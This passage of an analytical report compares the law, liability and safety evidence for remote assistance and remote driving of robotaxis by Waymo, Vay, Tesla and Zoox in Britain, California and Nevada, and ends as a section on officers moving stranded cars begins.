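In Great Britain, remote driving and automated driving have developed separately. The Law Commission advises the government on law reform in England and Wales. In *Remote Driving* (2023), it found that no rule expressly requires a driver to be in the vehicle, though several rules on vehicle construction and use assume the driver is inside, such as the requirement to have a proper view of the road.

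The Law Commission wanted the government to close this gap quickly. It proposed banning remote driving from beyond line of sight unless a safety driver is on board or the company has a Vehicle Special Order, which exempts a vehicle from particular construction and use rules. To get one, a company would have to submit a safety case, according to *Law Commission advice on remote driving*, a summary by the rental trade body BVRLA. In the long term, the Commission wanted companies that run remote driving to be licensed as Entities for Remote Driving Operation.

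Under these proposals, the remote driver would still be a driver, with the same responsibility for careless or dangerous driving as any other driver. But the Law Commission did not want remote drivers to face prosecution for things beyond their control, such as a failed connection. The company would face regulatory sanctions instead, and prosecution in serious cases. The Commission also recommended that victims receive compensation without having to prove fault, and that the government prohibit remote driving from abroad until international agreements make the rules enforceable.

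The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", which means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A remotely driven car fails the first part of this test because a person controls it. A car with a remote assistant passes both parts, provided that the assistant isn't also watching the road, ready to brake.

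The Act assigns responsibility to companies. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that travels without anyone on board who could take over also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the trip. The same company can fill both roles. A remote assistant would normally work for the licensed operator.

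Most of this system needs secondary legislation before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots without safety drivers from spring 2026 and planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. It consulted on permits for automated passenger services that summer, and in December it issued a wider call for evidence that included operator licensing. Parliament has settled who is responsible for an authorised vehicle, but several practical duties of the people who assist it depend on later rules.

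### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations in April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* takes its definitions of remote assistance and remote driving largely from SAE International. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same staff requirements to commercial services.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
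|---|---|---|
| What they may do | Give information or advice, set revised goals or tasks, or tell the ADS to make a safe stop | Perform part or all of the driving task in real time |
| Licence | A valid driving licence | A licence held for three years, plus a Remote Driver Permit |
| Driving record | No requirement | At most one violation point; not at fault in an injury crash; no drink or drug driving conviction in ten years |
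| Employment | Employee, contractor or other person the company authorises | The same |
| Hours | No specific limit | Federal limits for heavy trucks; none for cars |

The regulations treat a stop button as part of remote assistance, but BSI would probably count its use as remote driving. They require a remote assistant to be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path of travel. This requirement is consistent with the rest of the regulations if the assistant only tells the ADS to stop, because they class "real-time braking" by a person as remote driving. A company would face less legal risk if the button sent a request and the ADS did the braking.

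A driver is the person who drives or has actual physical control of an autonomous vehicle when the ADS isn't driving. This appears to include a remote driver. The regulations also define a "conventional mode", in which a person in the driver's seat controls the vehicle, so a remotely driven car is in neither conventional nor autonomous mode. The separate requirements for remote drivers cover most of this gap.

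In California, an operator like Tesla's, who normally gives advice but can take the controls, would need the permit and the clean record before taking over, however rarely that happened. Waymo's 2 mph tool is harder to classify. If prompting a car onto the shoulder counts as performing even part of the driving task, the few agents who may use the tool also need permits.

These rules don't obviously cover a service like Vay's. They govern manufacturers of autonomous vehicles, which California defines as vehicles with an ADS. A car with remote controls but no ADS falls outside that definition, so the state has detailed rules for remote driving as a backup to automation but not for remote driving by itself.

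Staff location matters less in California than in Germany. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a legislative hearing, reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can therefore meet the licence requirement. Markey's office objects to this, among other things.

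According to the same briefing, a taxi or ride-hailing driver in California may drive for at most 12 hours in 24 before taking a six-hour break, but a remote driver of a car has no such limit. Instead, the company must assess the risk of fatigue and explain how it will reduce it, which leaves more to the company's judgement than a fixed limit would.

#### Notices instead of fines

Police in California can now issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic rule. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes this as a power to cite companies for moving violations, but the notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly briefing. A person who gets a ticket for the same manoeuvre pays a fine and may eventually lose their licence. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within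 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

According to the briefing, it is also unclear what the DMV will do with the notices, or how a police officer could check that the company had submitted one. The DMV also has stronger powers, and can reduce a company's fleet, limit its hours or operating area, or require a person on board. Before the new rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and the briefing reports action against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. The DMV may well use the smaller sanctions more often. How seriously a company takes a notice will probably depend on whether repeated notices lead to one of these restrictions.

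### Nevada and federal law

Vay operates in Nevada, where the chapter of law on autonomous vehicles was written for vehicles with an ADS. When a Vay car is on its way to a customer, a person does all the driving remotely, so the state's general traffic law fits better. It defines a driver as a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle, and does not specify where that person must sit.

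On that reading, Vay's remote driver is the driver until the customer takes over, and can get an ordinary traffic ticket. This is an inference from general wording that long predates remote driving, and "actual physical control" is a slightly awkward description of someone in an office. But otherwise the moving car would have no driver and no ADS, which a court would be unlikely to accept.

Responsibility changes when the customer takes over from the remote driver. Vay would normally be liable for the negligence of a remote driver it employs. Once the customer is driving, a 2005 federal law generally protects the rental company from being held liable just for owning the car, unless the company was itself negligent. Liability for a crash during the rental therefore falls mostly on the customer and their insurer, though Vay could still be liable if, for example, it rented out a car with faulty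 brakes.

The federal agency NHTSA regulates vehicles and equipment, while the states license drivers and set traffic rules. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the self-driving system as the "driver" when it applied certain vehicle standards to Google's planned car. That interpretation helped determine which controls the car needed, but not who would pay for a crash or receive a ticket.

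Federal vehicle rules contain no general licence or training requirement for the remote staff of robotaxis. However, NHTSA can impose conditions when it grants a company an exemption to sell or operate a vehicle that doesn't meet the usual standards. Zoox told Markey that its exemption expressly permits TeleGuidance. NHTSA's approvals also imposed obligations on Zoox, including a requirement to keep its remote operators in the United States.

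The rules affect Zoox and Waymo differently because of their vehicles' controls, rather than anything their remote staff do. Zoox needs an exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Waymo uses vehicles with ordinary controls, so it can have agents in the Philippines give much the same kind of advice as Zoox's remote staff.

Markey has promised a bill on remote operators, which could replace state rules with one national standard. Congress has been slow to legislate on automated vehicles. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it died in the Senate, and House members took up a new version in early 2026. Congress would also have to decide how far a national law overrides state rules. For instance, California might lose its requirement that assistants hold a driving licence if Congress reserved the subject for NHTSA and NHTSA then did nothing.

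### One scraped van in three jurisdictions

Suppose an empty robotaxi goes round a delivery truck at low speed and scrapes a legally parked van. Nobody is hurt. In the first version, a remote assistant has suggested the path and the ADS is driving. In the second, a remote driver is steering and the ADS is off. In both, one company owns and runs the car and employs the remote assistant or driver. For Britain, the first version assumes that the government has authorised the vehicle under the 2024 Act.

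| Place and version | Driver or responsible entity | Who may be fined | Who compensates the van's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, suggested path | No human driver; the company as keeper | The company, if it breached its own duties; unsettled for the supervisor | The company's insurer, without proof of fault |
| Germany, remote driver | The remote driver | The remote driver | The company's insurer, without proof of fault |
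| Great Britain, suggested path | The authorised entity for the driving; the licensed operator for oversight | Either company, through the regulator | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |
| Great Britain, remote driver | The remote driver | The remote driver | The car's insurer, if the owner proves negligence |
| California, suggested path | The company | Police may send the company a notice, with no specified penalty | The company or its insurer, if the owner proves negligence or a defect |
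| California, remote driver | The remote driver, on the DMV's definition | The remote driver | The company or its insurer, if the owner proves negligence |

The van's owner is best off in Germany, where the owner can claim directly from the keeper's insurer in either version, regardless of who was driving. The regulation also requires the keeper to give stored driving data to someone who needs it to pursue a claim after a remote driving crash. The owner might not need the data to get paid, but the company and its equipment supplier might argue over it later.

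In Britain, the owner of a damaged parked van has an easier claim if the car that hit it was driving itself than if someone was driving it remotely. Under a 2018 Act, amended by the 2024 Act, the insurer pays for damage caused by a self-driving car and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Against a remote driver, the owner has to prove carelessness. That will usually be simple when the van was parked, but if the picture froze for half a second just before the scrape, the driver may have done nothing wrong, and the owner would have to show that the company was at fault for the connection. The Law Commission's proposal for no-fault compensation would remove this difference.

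The first British version also has a weak point. If the assistant was watching the car, ready to stop it, the car wasn't travelling "autonomously" as the Act defines it, and the insurer might argue that the easier rule doesn't apply. A company that adds closer human supervision to make a difficult manoeuvre safer could therefore make the legal position worse for the people around the car.

California leaves more to the ordinary law of negligence. The owner could argue that the assistant chose a path that was too narrow, or that the ADS should have detected the van and rejected the path. Either way, it makes sense for the owner to sue the company, so the owner may not need to prove which mistake mattered more. The California DMV requires companies to show, before they deploy, that they can pay damages for collisions their vehicles cause. If the remote driver is a contractor, however, the company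 may dispute whether it is liable for that person's negligence.

In all three places, a driver who hits a parked vehicle normally has to stop and leave their details or report the crash, but an empty car can't leave a note. The German regulation addresses this by requiring the safety concept to explain how the company will comply with traffic rules that assume the driver is in the car. A company could meet the duty by sending someone or telephoning the police, provided that the remote driver notices the collision. A light touch at walking pace may be hard to detect on camera, and a remote driver can't feel it.

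The German supervisor's position is the least certain entry in the table. The Act forbids the supervisor to approve a manoeuvre that endangers traffic, but here the supervisor may have approved a reasonable path that the vehicle followed badly. The logs would have to show where the approved path ran, where the car went, and whether the supervisor could see the van. If the path itself ran too close, an injured person could try to prove that the supervisor was negligent. The owner of a scraped van has little reason to do so, since the keeper's insurer pays anyway.

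### Should the company or the person be liable?

The case for holding the company liable is strongest for remote assistants, because the company designs the question, chooses the pictures the assistant sees and sets the number of requests per shift. It also decides whether one person's answer is enough to move the car. In the Austin case, fining the agent would not have changed any of those decisions.

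Personal fines could also make assistants too cautious. An assistant who risks a penalty for approving a route, but not for declining one, has a good reason to leave the car where it is, which delays passengers and other traffic. If the assistant works overseas, a fine may also be almost impossible to collect. The company is easier to penalize because it has a local permit, insurance and a fleet that a regulator can restrict. It is also better able to fix the problem.

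Koopman's concern about job titles and accountability also supports making the company liable for the combined result of its software and its staff. Otherwise, if the law treats an assistant as neither a driver nor anyone else with a duty of care, and the company blames the assistant's answer for a crash, the victim could end up arguing with both the company and the assistant.

Personal responsibility is easier to justify for remote driving, because the remote driver chooses the speed and direction from moment to moment and can usually stop. It would be odd to treat a remote driver who drives drunk or ignores a red light more leniently than a taxi driver who does the same. A penalty, unlike an internal reprimand, also follows the driver to their next employer. Germany bars anyone with more than three penalty points from working as a remote driver, and California bars applicants with more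 than one violation point.

Vay's case for safety relies on the quality of its drivers, so it has little basis for objecting to legal duties on them. But remote drivers don't choose the network, the cameras or the length of their shifts. The Law Commission's distinction therefore seems right. A driver should be responsible for failing to look at a working video feed, and the company for a delayed one.

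This line is hard to apply when network delay contributes to a crash. Suppose the delay rises to 0.3 seconds and the station warns the driver, who slows down, but not enough, and hits something. The German regulation requires the driver to reach the lower speed, even though the network caused the danger. A prosecutor would need to know when the warning appeared and how quickly anyone could safely have responded. The company holds the relevant records and has a stake in the outcome.

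A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when responsibility is not clearly divided. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver on board, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators criticised her inattention and Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

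Vasquez had a duty to watch the road and could brake, so her case is closer to a remote driver's than to a Waymo agent's. It still shows how easily criminal liability falls on the last person who could have prevented a crash. A remote assistant is even easier to blame, because the company has a recording of the assistant's answer but may not be able to explain simply why its software acted on it.

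The company should compensate victims in both models, without their having to prove who made the mistake. Remote drivers should remain personally answerable for careless driving within their control. For remote assistants, personal penalties make sense for deliberate or reckless conduct, such as approving routes without looking at the pictures, but the company should be responsible for an honest wrong answer. Germany already comes close to this. California makes the company liable only in part, because its traffic notices impose no set cost on the company and the van's owner must still prove under civil law that somebody or something was at fault.

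## What evidence stands behind each model's safety claims

Waymo has good evidence that its service as a whole crashes less often than human drivers do, but there is much less public evidence on remote advice and remote driving taken separately. To show that a service is safer than human driving, a company needs to compare the service's crashes per mile with a fair human rate. To show that remote advice is safe, it needs evidence about the advice itself. A remote driving company needs a crash rate for the miles its staff drive.

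### Waymo's crash comparison

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
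|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's reported reduction in serious injuries has grown with each update. In February 2026 Waymo cited a 90% reduction over 127 million miles, a total that runs to September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reported 92% at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% at 220 million. Better software may explain some of the change, but each total includes all the earlier miles, so the figures are not independent confirmations.

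Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo then adjusts the human rates for where its cars drive, since crowded districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It leaves out freeways, where it doesn't yet have enough miles for a comparison.

Waymo also adjusts its estimate of the human injury crash rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

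Waymo's crash rate is for its own vehicles, so a fair human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashes for human drivers would make Waymo look almost twice as bad relative to people as it is.

The serious-injury result is based on very few crashes. The benchmark implies about 58 over Waymo's mileage, and Waymo had about three, or 95% fewer. Waymo could have had only three by chance even if its long-run average for that distance were nearly nine. That average would still be about 85% below the benchmark. Waymo also relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks each case as unknown until the report arrives. A few late reports could therefore change the 95% figure noticeably, but they would be unlikely to reverse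 the result.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because even 271 million miles are too few for a statistically significant result.

Waymo does best at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48%, from the 169 human drivers would have had to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals include crashes in which another driver runs into a stopped Waymo. They leave out crashes without contact with the Waymo, such as when a stuck Waymo makes two other drivers swerve into each other.

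The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. This is the right comparison for estimating how Waymo changes safety on today's roads, but it can't show whether Waymo is safer than a sober professional driver. Waymo says there are no public data for a comparison with taxi drivers.

### Checks by other researchers

Waymo's method has been peer reviewed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier papers from Waymo's own research, both by Kusano and colleagues. The 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The 2025 paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

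The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

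IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. This agreement is more persuasive than another update from Waymo would be, because IIHS cleaned the data itself and had no stake in the result.

The results vary by city, however. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on a small sample. Waymo now reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, which is much larger than the IIHS figure. Both figures can be right, because IIHS also counted minor crashes and studied earlier years.

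Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo describes a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covers 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. When the comparison was limited to recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain very little of Waymo's advantage. The study isn't independent, because Waymo took part in it.

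IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to publish their mileage and no other company does. It counted 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles, but without Zoox's mileage there is no way to tell whether that is a high or low rate.

### What Waymo's record can't separate

Waymo's crash rate measures the combined effect of the ADS, its remote agents and its choice of streets. Waymo doesn't claim that the rate measures the software alone, and such a claim would be hard to reconcile with its statement that Remote Assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

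The crash record puts an upper limit on the harm that Waymo's remote assistance agents could have caused. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes over the whole period. Even if bad advice from agents caused all of them, the service still had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

It is much harder to estimate how safely the cars would drive without remote help. Two fleets could have the same crash rate even if agents changed what a car did once every 10,000 miles in one and once every 10 miles in the other. The first fleet's crash rate would mostly reflect its software, while the second's might depend a good deal on its agents. All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned declined to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

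Crash statistics also exclude bad advice that doesn't lead to a crash, as when a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus on an agent's wrong answer but didn't hit anyone.

Waymo could narrow the gap by marking in its public crash data whether an agent had answered a request in the minute before each crash. That alone wouldn't show the effect of the advice, because cars request help in difficult places, where they would probably crash more often whatever the agent said. Waymo could better measure the effect by replaying past sessions in simulation without the agent's answer to see whether the car would have waited, got through on its own or hit something.

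### Vay's rules and its missing crash rate

Vay's safety case is based on working rules that Nexar says address the main causes of fatal accidents. Removing a known cause of crashes is a good reason to expect fewer of them, but the total also depends on any new crash risks that remote driving adds.

Suppose, for illustration, that speeding, alcohol, fatigue and distraction account for 40% of crashes, and that Vay's rules eliminate all of these. If delayed video and the missing feel of the car made the remaining kinds of crash 70% more frequent, the total would be 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02 times what it was before, so the rules would not have reduced crashes overall. If remote driving made the remaining kinds only 10% more frequent, the total would fall by about a third. Only a measured crash rate could distinguish these cases.

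Vay's announcements count cars and rides but give no total for miles driven remotely or for crashes. NHTSA's crash reporting order concerns automated driving systems, so it probably doesn't cover a Vay car with a person doing all the driving.

The best public data come from training. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) covers 25 trainees who drove Vay's cars remotely in Las Vegas between August 2023 and December 2024. Hans works in Vay's operational safety department. The trainees drove 14,292 km (about 8,900 miles) with a safety driver on board, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, in daylight and without rain.

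The safety drivers intervened 183 times, or about once every 78 km, because of something the trainee did or failed to do. This count excludes interventions for technical faults or other people's mistakes. In 104 cases, the trainee had forced or would have forced other traffic to react, but not with an emergency manoeuvre, or had committed a minor violation such as missing a stop sign. Only two cases carried a significant chance of damage to the car, and in one of them the likely damage was minor.

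Interventions fell steeply over each trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience needed significantly more interventions than those with 200 to 500 km, but further practice up to 800 km made no significant difference. Some of the improvement could come from weaker trainees leaving, if any did. Still, the pattern supports Vay's reported requirement of 1,000 km before certification, which is well past the 400 km where interventions levelled off.

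These figures can't be turned into a crash rate, because a safety driver steps in before anyone knows whether there would have been a collision, and because Vay's working drivers have more experience than the trainees. The study does show which parts of the job are hard. Eleven of the 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire said braking was difficult, because they can't feel the car slow down and find distance and speed hard to judge on a screen.

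Recordings from another 2,644 km, some of it with nobody in the car, included 558 harsh braking events. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, they were going faster than 12 mph in 89% of cases. The threshold for "harsh" is fairly mild, since braking at that rate would stop a car going 25 mph in about 25 metres. Hans and Adamy also had no recordings of the same people driving the same streets from inside the car, so the study can't show how much of the harsh braking was due to remote driving.

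### How little 240,000 miles can prove

Even a record with no crashes would only put an upper limit on Vay's crash rate. The *rule of three* estimates that limit. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A crash-free record over *n* miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/*n*.

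Assume that each of the 60,000 Vay rides that X107.5 reports involved 4 miles of remote driving, which may be too generous because some rentals involve none. That makes 240,000 miles. If Vay had no crashes at all, the highest rate consistent with its record would be:

3 ÷ 240,000 = one crash per 80,000 miles

IIHS puts the rate for human drivers at 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one per 246,000 miles. At that rate, drivers would cover Vay's 240,000 miles without a reportable crash about 38% of the time. If Vay's crash rate were three times as high, it would still have no reportable crashes over that distance about one time in twenty. A single crash would raise the 95% upper limit on Vay's rate to about one per 51,000 miles.

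To rule out the human rate, Vay would need roughly 740,000 clean miles, or 185,000 rentals on the same assumption, which a growing company could reach. For serious injuries, Waymo's benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so Vay would need about 14 million clean miles. That would take more than 60 years at its average pace in the nine months to April 2026. These benchmarks come from other cities and faster traffic, so the right target for short trips at 25 mph in Las Vegas would differ.

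Tesla's sample is small too. Electrek put Tesla's unsupervised total at about 380,000 miles in July 2026. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had one or two reportable crashes over that distance. Motorhead's later count of nearly 2 million driverless miles would support firmer conclusions about the service as a whole, but remote operators drove only a tiny share of those miles, and the exact share is unpublished.

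Mismatched crash definitions can mislead even more than small numbers. Freiberger's *Tesla Robotaxi Teleoperators Are Crashing Cars Into Fences and Barricades* compares one Tesla crash per 57,000 miles with one per 229,000 for human drivers. The human figure is close to IIHS's rate for police-reportable crashes, while the Tesla figure apparently includes minor contacts. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were police-reportable, the share IIHS found in earlier robotaxi data, Tesla's rate would be one per 259,000 miles. The true share is probably higher because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in 2025. Even so, the fourfold difference is not good evidence that Tesla's cars are four times as dangerous.

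### Why delay matters more with hands on the wheel

Network delay affects a remote driver continuously. The driver sees where the car was a moment ago and has to wait to see the effect of each turn of the wheel. A driver who corrects again before the first correction shows on the screen can make the car weave. In remote assistance, the same delay mainly makes the assistant's answer arrive later.

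Markey's office treats a delay of 300 milliseconds as potentially dangerous, a figure that comes from a 2019 paper on remote driving by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The companies gave the office one-way delays, but a remote driver needs the video to arrive and the command to get back. If Waymo's delays are equally long in each direction, the round trip takes about 300 milliseconds from its American centres and 500 from those abroad. By the office's standard, Waymo's overseas link would be poorly suited to remote driving, which is consistent with Waymo's decision to use it only for advice.

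In 300 milliseconds, a car travels about 3.4 metres at 25 mph (Vay's approximate cap), 1.3 metres at Tesla's 10 mph limit, and 0.3 metres at the 2 mph of Waymo's shoulder tool. The extra distance at 25 mph can mean stopping on a crosswalk instead of before it, but at 2 mph it matters only in a very tight space.

A lower speed also shortens the distance the car travels while the remote driver reacts and brakes. If the driver needs one second to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, a car with a 300-millisecond delay needs about 23.5 metres to stop from 25 mph. Cutting the delay to 100 milliseconds would save 2.2 metres, while slowing to 20 mph would save about 6. Lowering the speed cap may therefore improve safety more than a better network would, although a slower car obstructs the traffic behind it more.

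Tesla's limit also has some support in research. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Cummings and colleagues, who consider it unsafe to make a remote operator take over a fast-moving car within seconds. In their view, a takeover is safe only when the car is travelling below 10 mph or has already pulled over. Tesla's rule, under which remote driving starts at 2 mph or less and ends at 10 mph, falls within those bounds.

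### Experiments that compare ways of helping

Crash records from different companies can't show whether advice or remote driving works better in the same situation, since the cars, streets and software all differ. An experiment could, but when Brecht and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024, they found no study that compared direct control with choosing among paths or placing waypoints.

Researchers mostly compared direct control with other forms of remote driving. Adding an onboard controller that blocks dangerous inputs reduced collisions. In one simulation study, drivers who sent the car a trajectory to follow coped better with delay and slippery roads than those who steered directly, but took longer to finish. In the only comparison that involved remote assistance, operators who corrected the car's list of detected objects had a lower mental load than those who drove remotely.

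Brecht and colleagues then held a workshop, where experts expected relabelling an object to take the least time of the six methods, choosing a path the next least, and direct control the most. Nobody timed an operator using any of them. The ranking also rests on the assumption that an assistant could disconnect as soon as they sent the answer, which wouldn't hold if someone had to watch the car carry it out.

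Colley and colleagues ran the most comprehensive of the newer experiments, asking 23 people with no experience of remote operation to guide simulated cars through motorway roadworks. Each participant used three methods: choosing one of the paths the software suggested, clicking waypoints, and drawing a trajectory with the mouse. Between one and four cars needed help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get all of them through.

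| Measure | Choosing a path | Placing waypoints | Drawing a trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest inputs needed per car, without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload, on a 20-point scale (lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 82 | 65 | 58 |
| Deviation from the lane centre, summed over distance (lower is better) | 96 | 132 | 130 |

Participants also missed the most requests when drawing trajectories, especially with four cars waiting. They left cars unattended for the shortest time when choosing paths. More requests made the job harder with every method, and average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

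Path choice did so well partly because the software had already generated usable paths. It appears to have offered roughly one per lane, so any choice would keep the car near the middle of a lane. On a real street, a car may need help because it can't produce a usable path, and the operator then has nothing to choose from. The simulated cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions in all three conditions, which is why Colley and colleagues treated even drawn trajectories as assistance.

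The experiment left out direct control and network delay, so it supports path choice over other forms of advice but can't settle the argument with Vay. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) tested three sets of remote driving controls with a miniature vehicle. Its results are useful for designing a driving station, but it didn't compare remote driving with advice either. *Guiding, not Driving* (February 2025) still listed a direct comparison as future work. The plan was for non-experts to resolve the same difficult scenes by both methods, with a hidden person playing the part of the car's AI.

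That would be a good start, but the operators should be trained, because Vay's trainees improved a lot in their first few hundred kilometres. The test should also include realistic delays and scenes in which all the software's suggestions are wrong. Otherwise it would measure how quickly people approve good suggestions, which is the easiest part of an assistant's job.

### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
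|---|---|---|
| Waymo's service crashes less than human drivers | 271.3 million miles in Waymo's data; an independent IIHS study; insurance claims | A significant result for deaths; a comparison on freeways |
| Remote advice doesn't make Waymo's cars less safe | A low crash rate for cars and agents together, which limits the possible harm | How often advice changes what a car does, and what follows when it does |
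| The ADS refuses dangerous advice | Company descriptions; at least one failure, in Austin | Refusal rates in tests with deliberately wrong answers |
| Other advice-only services are as safe as Waymo's | Crash reports; Zoox's own risk estimates | Driverless mileage and crash rates |
| Vay's rules remove common causes of crashes | The speed cap, driver selection and supervision | Proof that remote driving doesn't add as much risk as the rules remove |
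| Vay's remote driving is safer than ordinary driving | Interventions during training, with steep early improvement | Remote miles, crashes and a human rate for similar trips |
| Tesla's low-speed takeovers carry little risk | Five crash reports, one with minor injuries | The number of takeovers and the distance driven remotely |
| Advice works better than remote driving for most blocked cars | Expert rankings; simulator tests of different kinds of advice | A direct comparison with trained operators and realistic delay |

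## How stranded vehicles get moved

The difference between remote advice and remote driving matters most when advice has failed and a car is blocking the road. A remote operator may be able to drive the car clear. Otherwise, the company sends a field crew, or a police officer or firefighter gets in and moves it. Tesla allows remote control at up to 10 mph. Waymo's only remote driving tool is for moving a car off a fast road at 2 mph, so nearly every Waymo that advice can't free has to wait for someone to reach it.

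### What a field crew does

Waymo calls its crew Roadside Assistance and explains the procedure on its help pages for riders. When a car stops and can't continue, support staff call the passenger through the car's speakers or by phone, send a specialist, and stay on the line. The car's screen shows the specialist's name and picture, along with a map where the passenger can follow the specialist's vehicle. Waymo promises that help will arrive "within a few minutes".

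The specialist wears a yellow safety vest and parks nearby. If the area isn't safe, the crew may work with police to put traffic cones around the car before anyone approaches it. The specialist then unlocks the doors from outside, gets into the driver's seat and drives the passenger to the original destination. Presumably a second person drives the specialist's own vehicle away, or the specialist goes back for it later.

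This works only if the car still runs. After a crash or with a flat battery, it may need a tow, which Waymo's Event Response Team arranges.

Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel or pedals while they wait. That makes sense, because a rider may be drunk or have no licence. But it also means that a stranded car can block a lane until another driver arrives, even if a rider is capable of moving it.

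Waymo also tells riders that it monitors all its active cars. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ryan McNamara's statement to Senator Markey that remote assistants don't continuously monitor vehicles, because a company can detect that a car has stopped without having anyone watch the road for it.

Because a Zoox has no controls inside, its field staff have to steer it remotely or call a tow truck. Zoox relies on remote driving more than Waymo does to move stranded vehicles, although the driver stands near the car rather than sitting in an office.

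### Who the crews work for

Waymo describes Roadside Assistance as a dedicated team, and it also uses local towing companies. It has not said how many people are on the team, whether other companies supply any of them, or how it will staff the roughly 20 cities it plans to enter, according to Blasting News' *Waymo, robotaxi in panne* (2026).

Less is known about field staff at Tesla and Zoox. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey mentions a "Tesla field representative" who can recover a car manually, but gives no crew size or response time. Zoox's letter doesn't discuss its field staff. Markey had asked about remote staff, so neither company was evading a question, but the omission matters because a company can keep its remote staff small if it has plenty of people on the street, and the reverse may also be true.

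Waymo also pays outsiders for small jobs, such as closing doors. Its cars won't drive off if a sensor detects an unlatched door, and they can't close it themselves. Jacobs's *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* describes tow operators in Los Angeles who get these jobs through an app called Honk, for a little over $20 a door. Waymo acknowledges the arrangement but says door problems are "not too common". One operator gets up to three calls a week, some for cars that ran out of charge before reaching a charger. Waymo has also arranged for DoorDash's delivery workers to close doors, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026).

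Another operator quoted in the article said that her staff can spend from 10 minutes to an hour looking for the car, and that some streets are too narrow to get a full-size tow truck near it. A rescue can therefore take much longer when the nearest available help is a tow truck. These delays involve contractors, so they don't disprove Waymo's promise about its own crew.

Remote staff cannot shut a door or change a tyre, whether they advise a car or drive it. A company that gave them full control of every car would still need people nearby to do these jobs.

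### When an officer drives the car away

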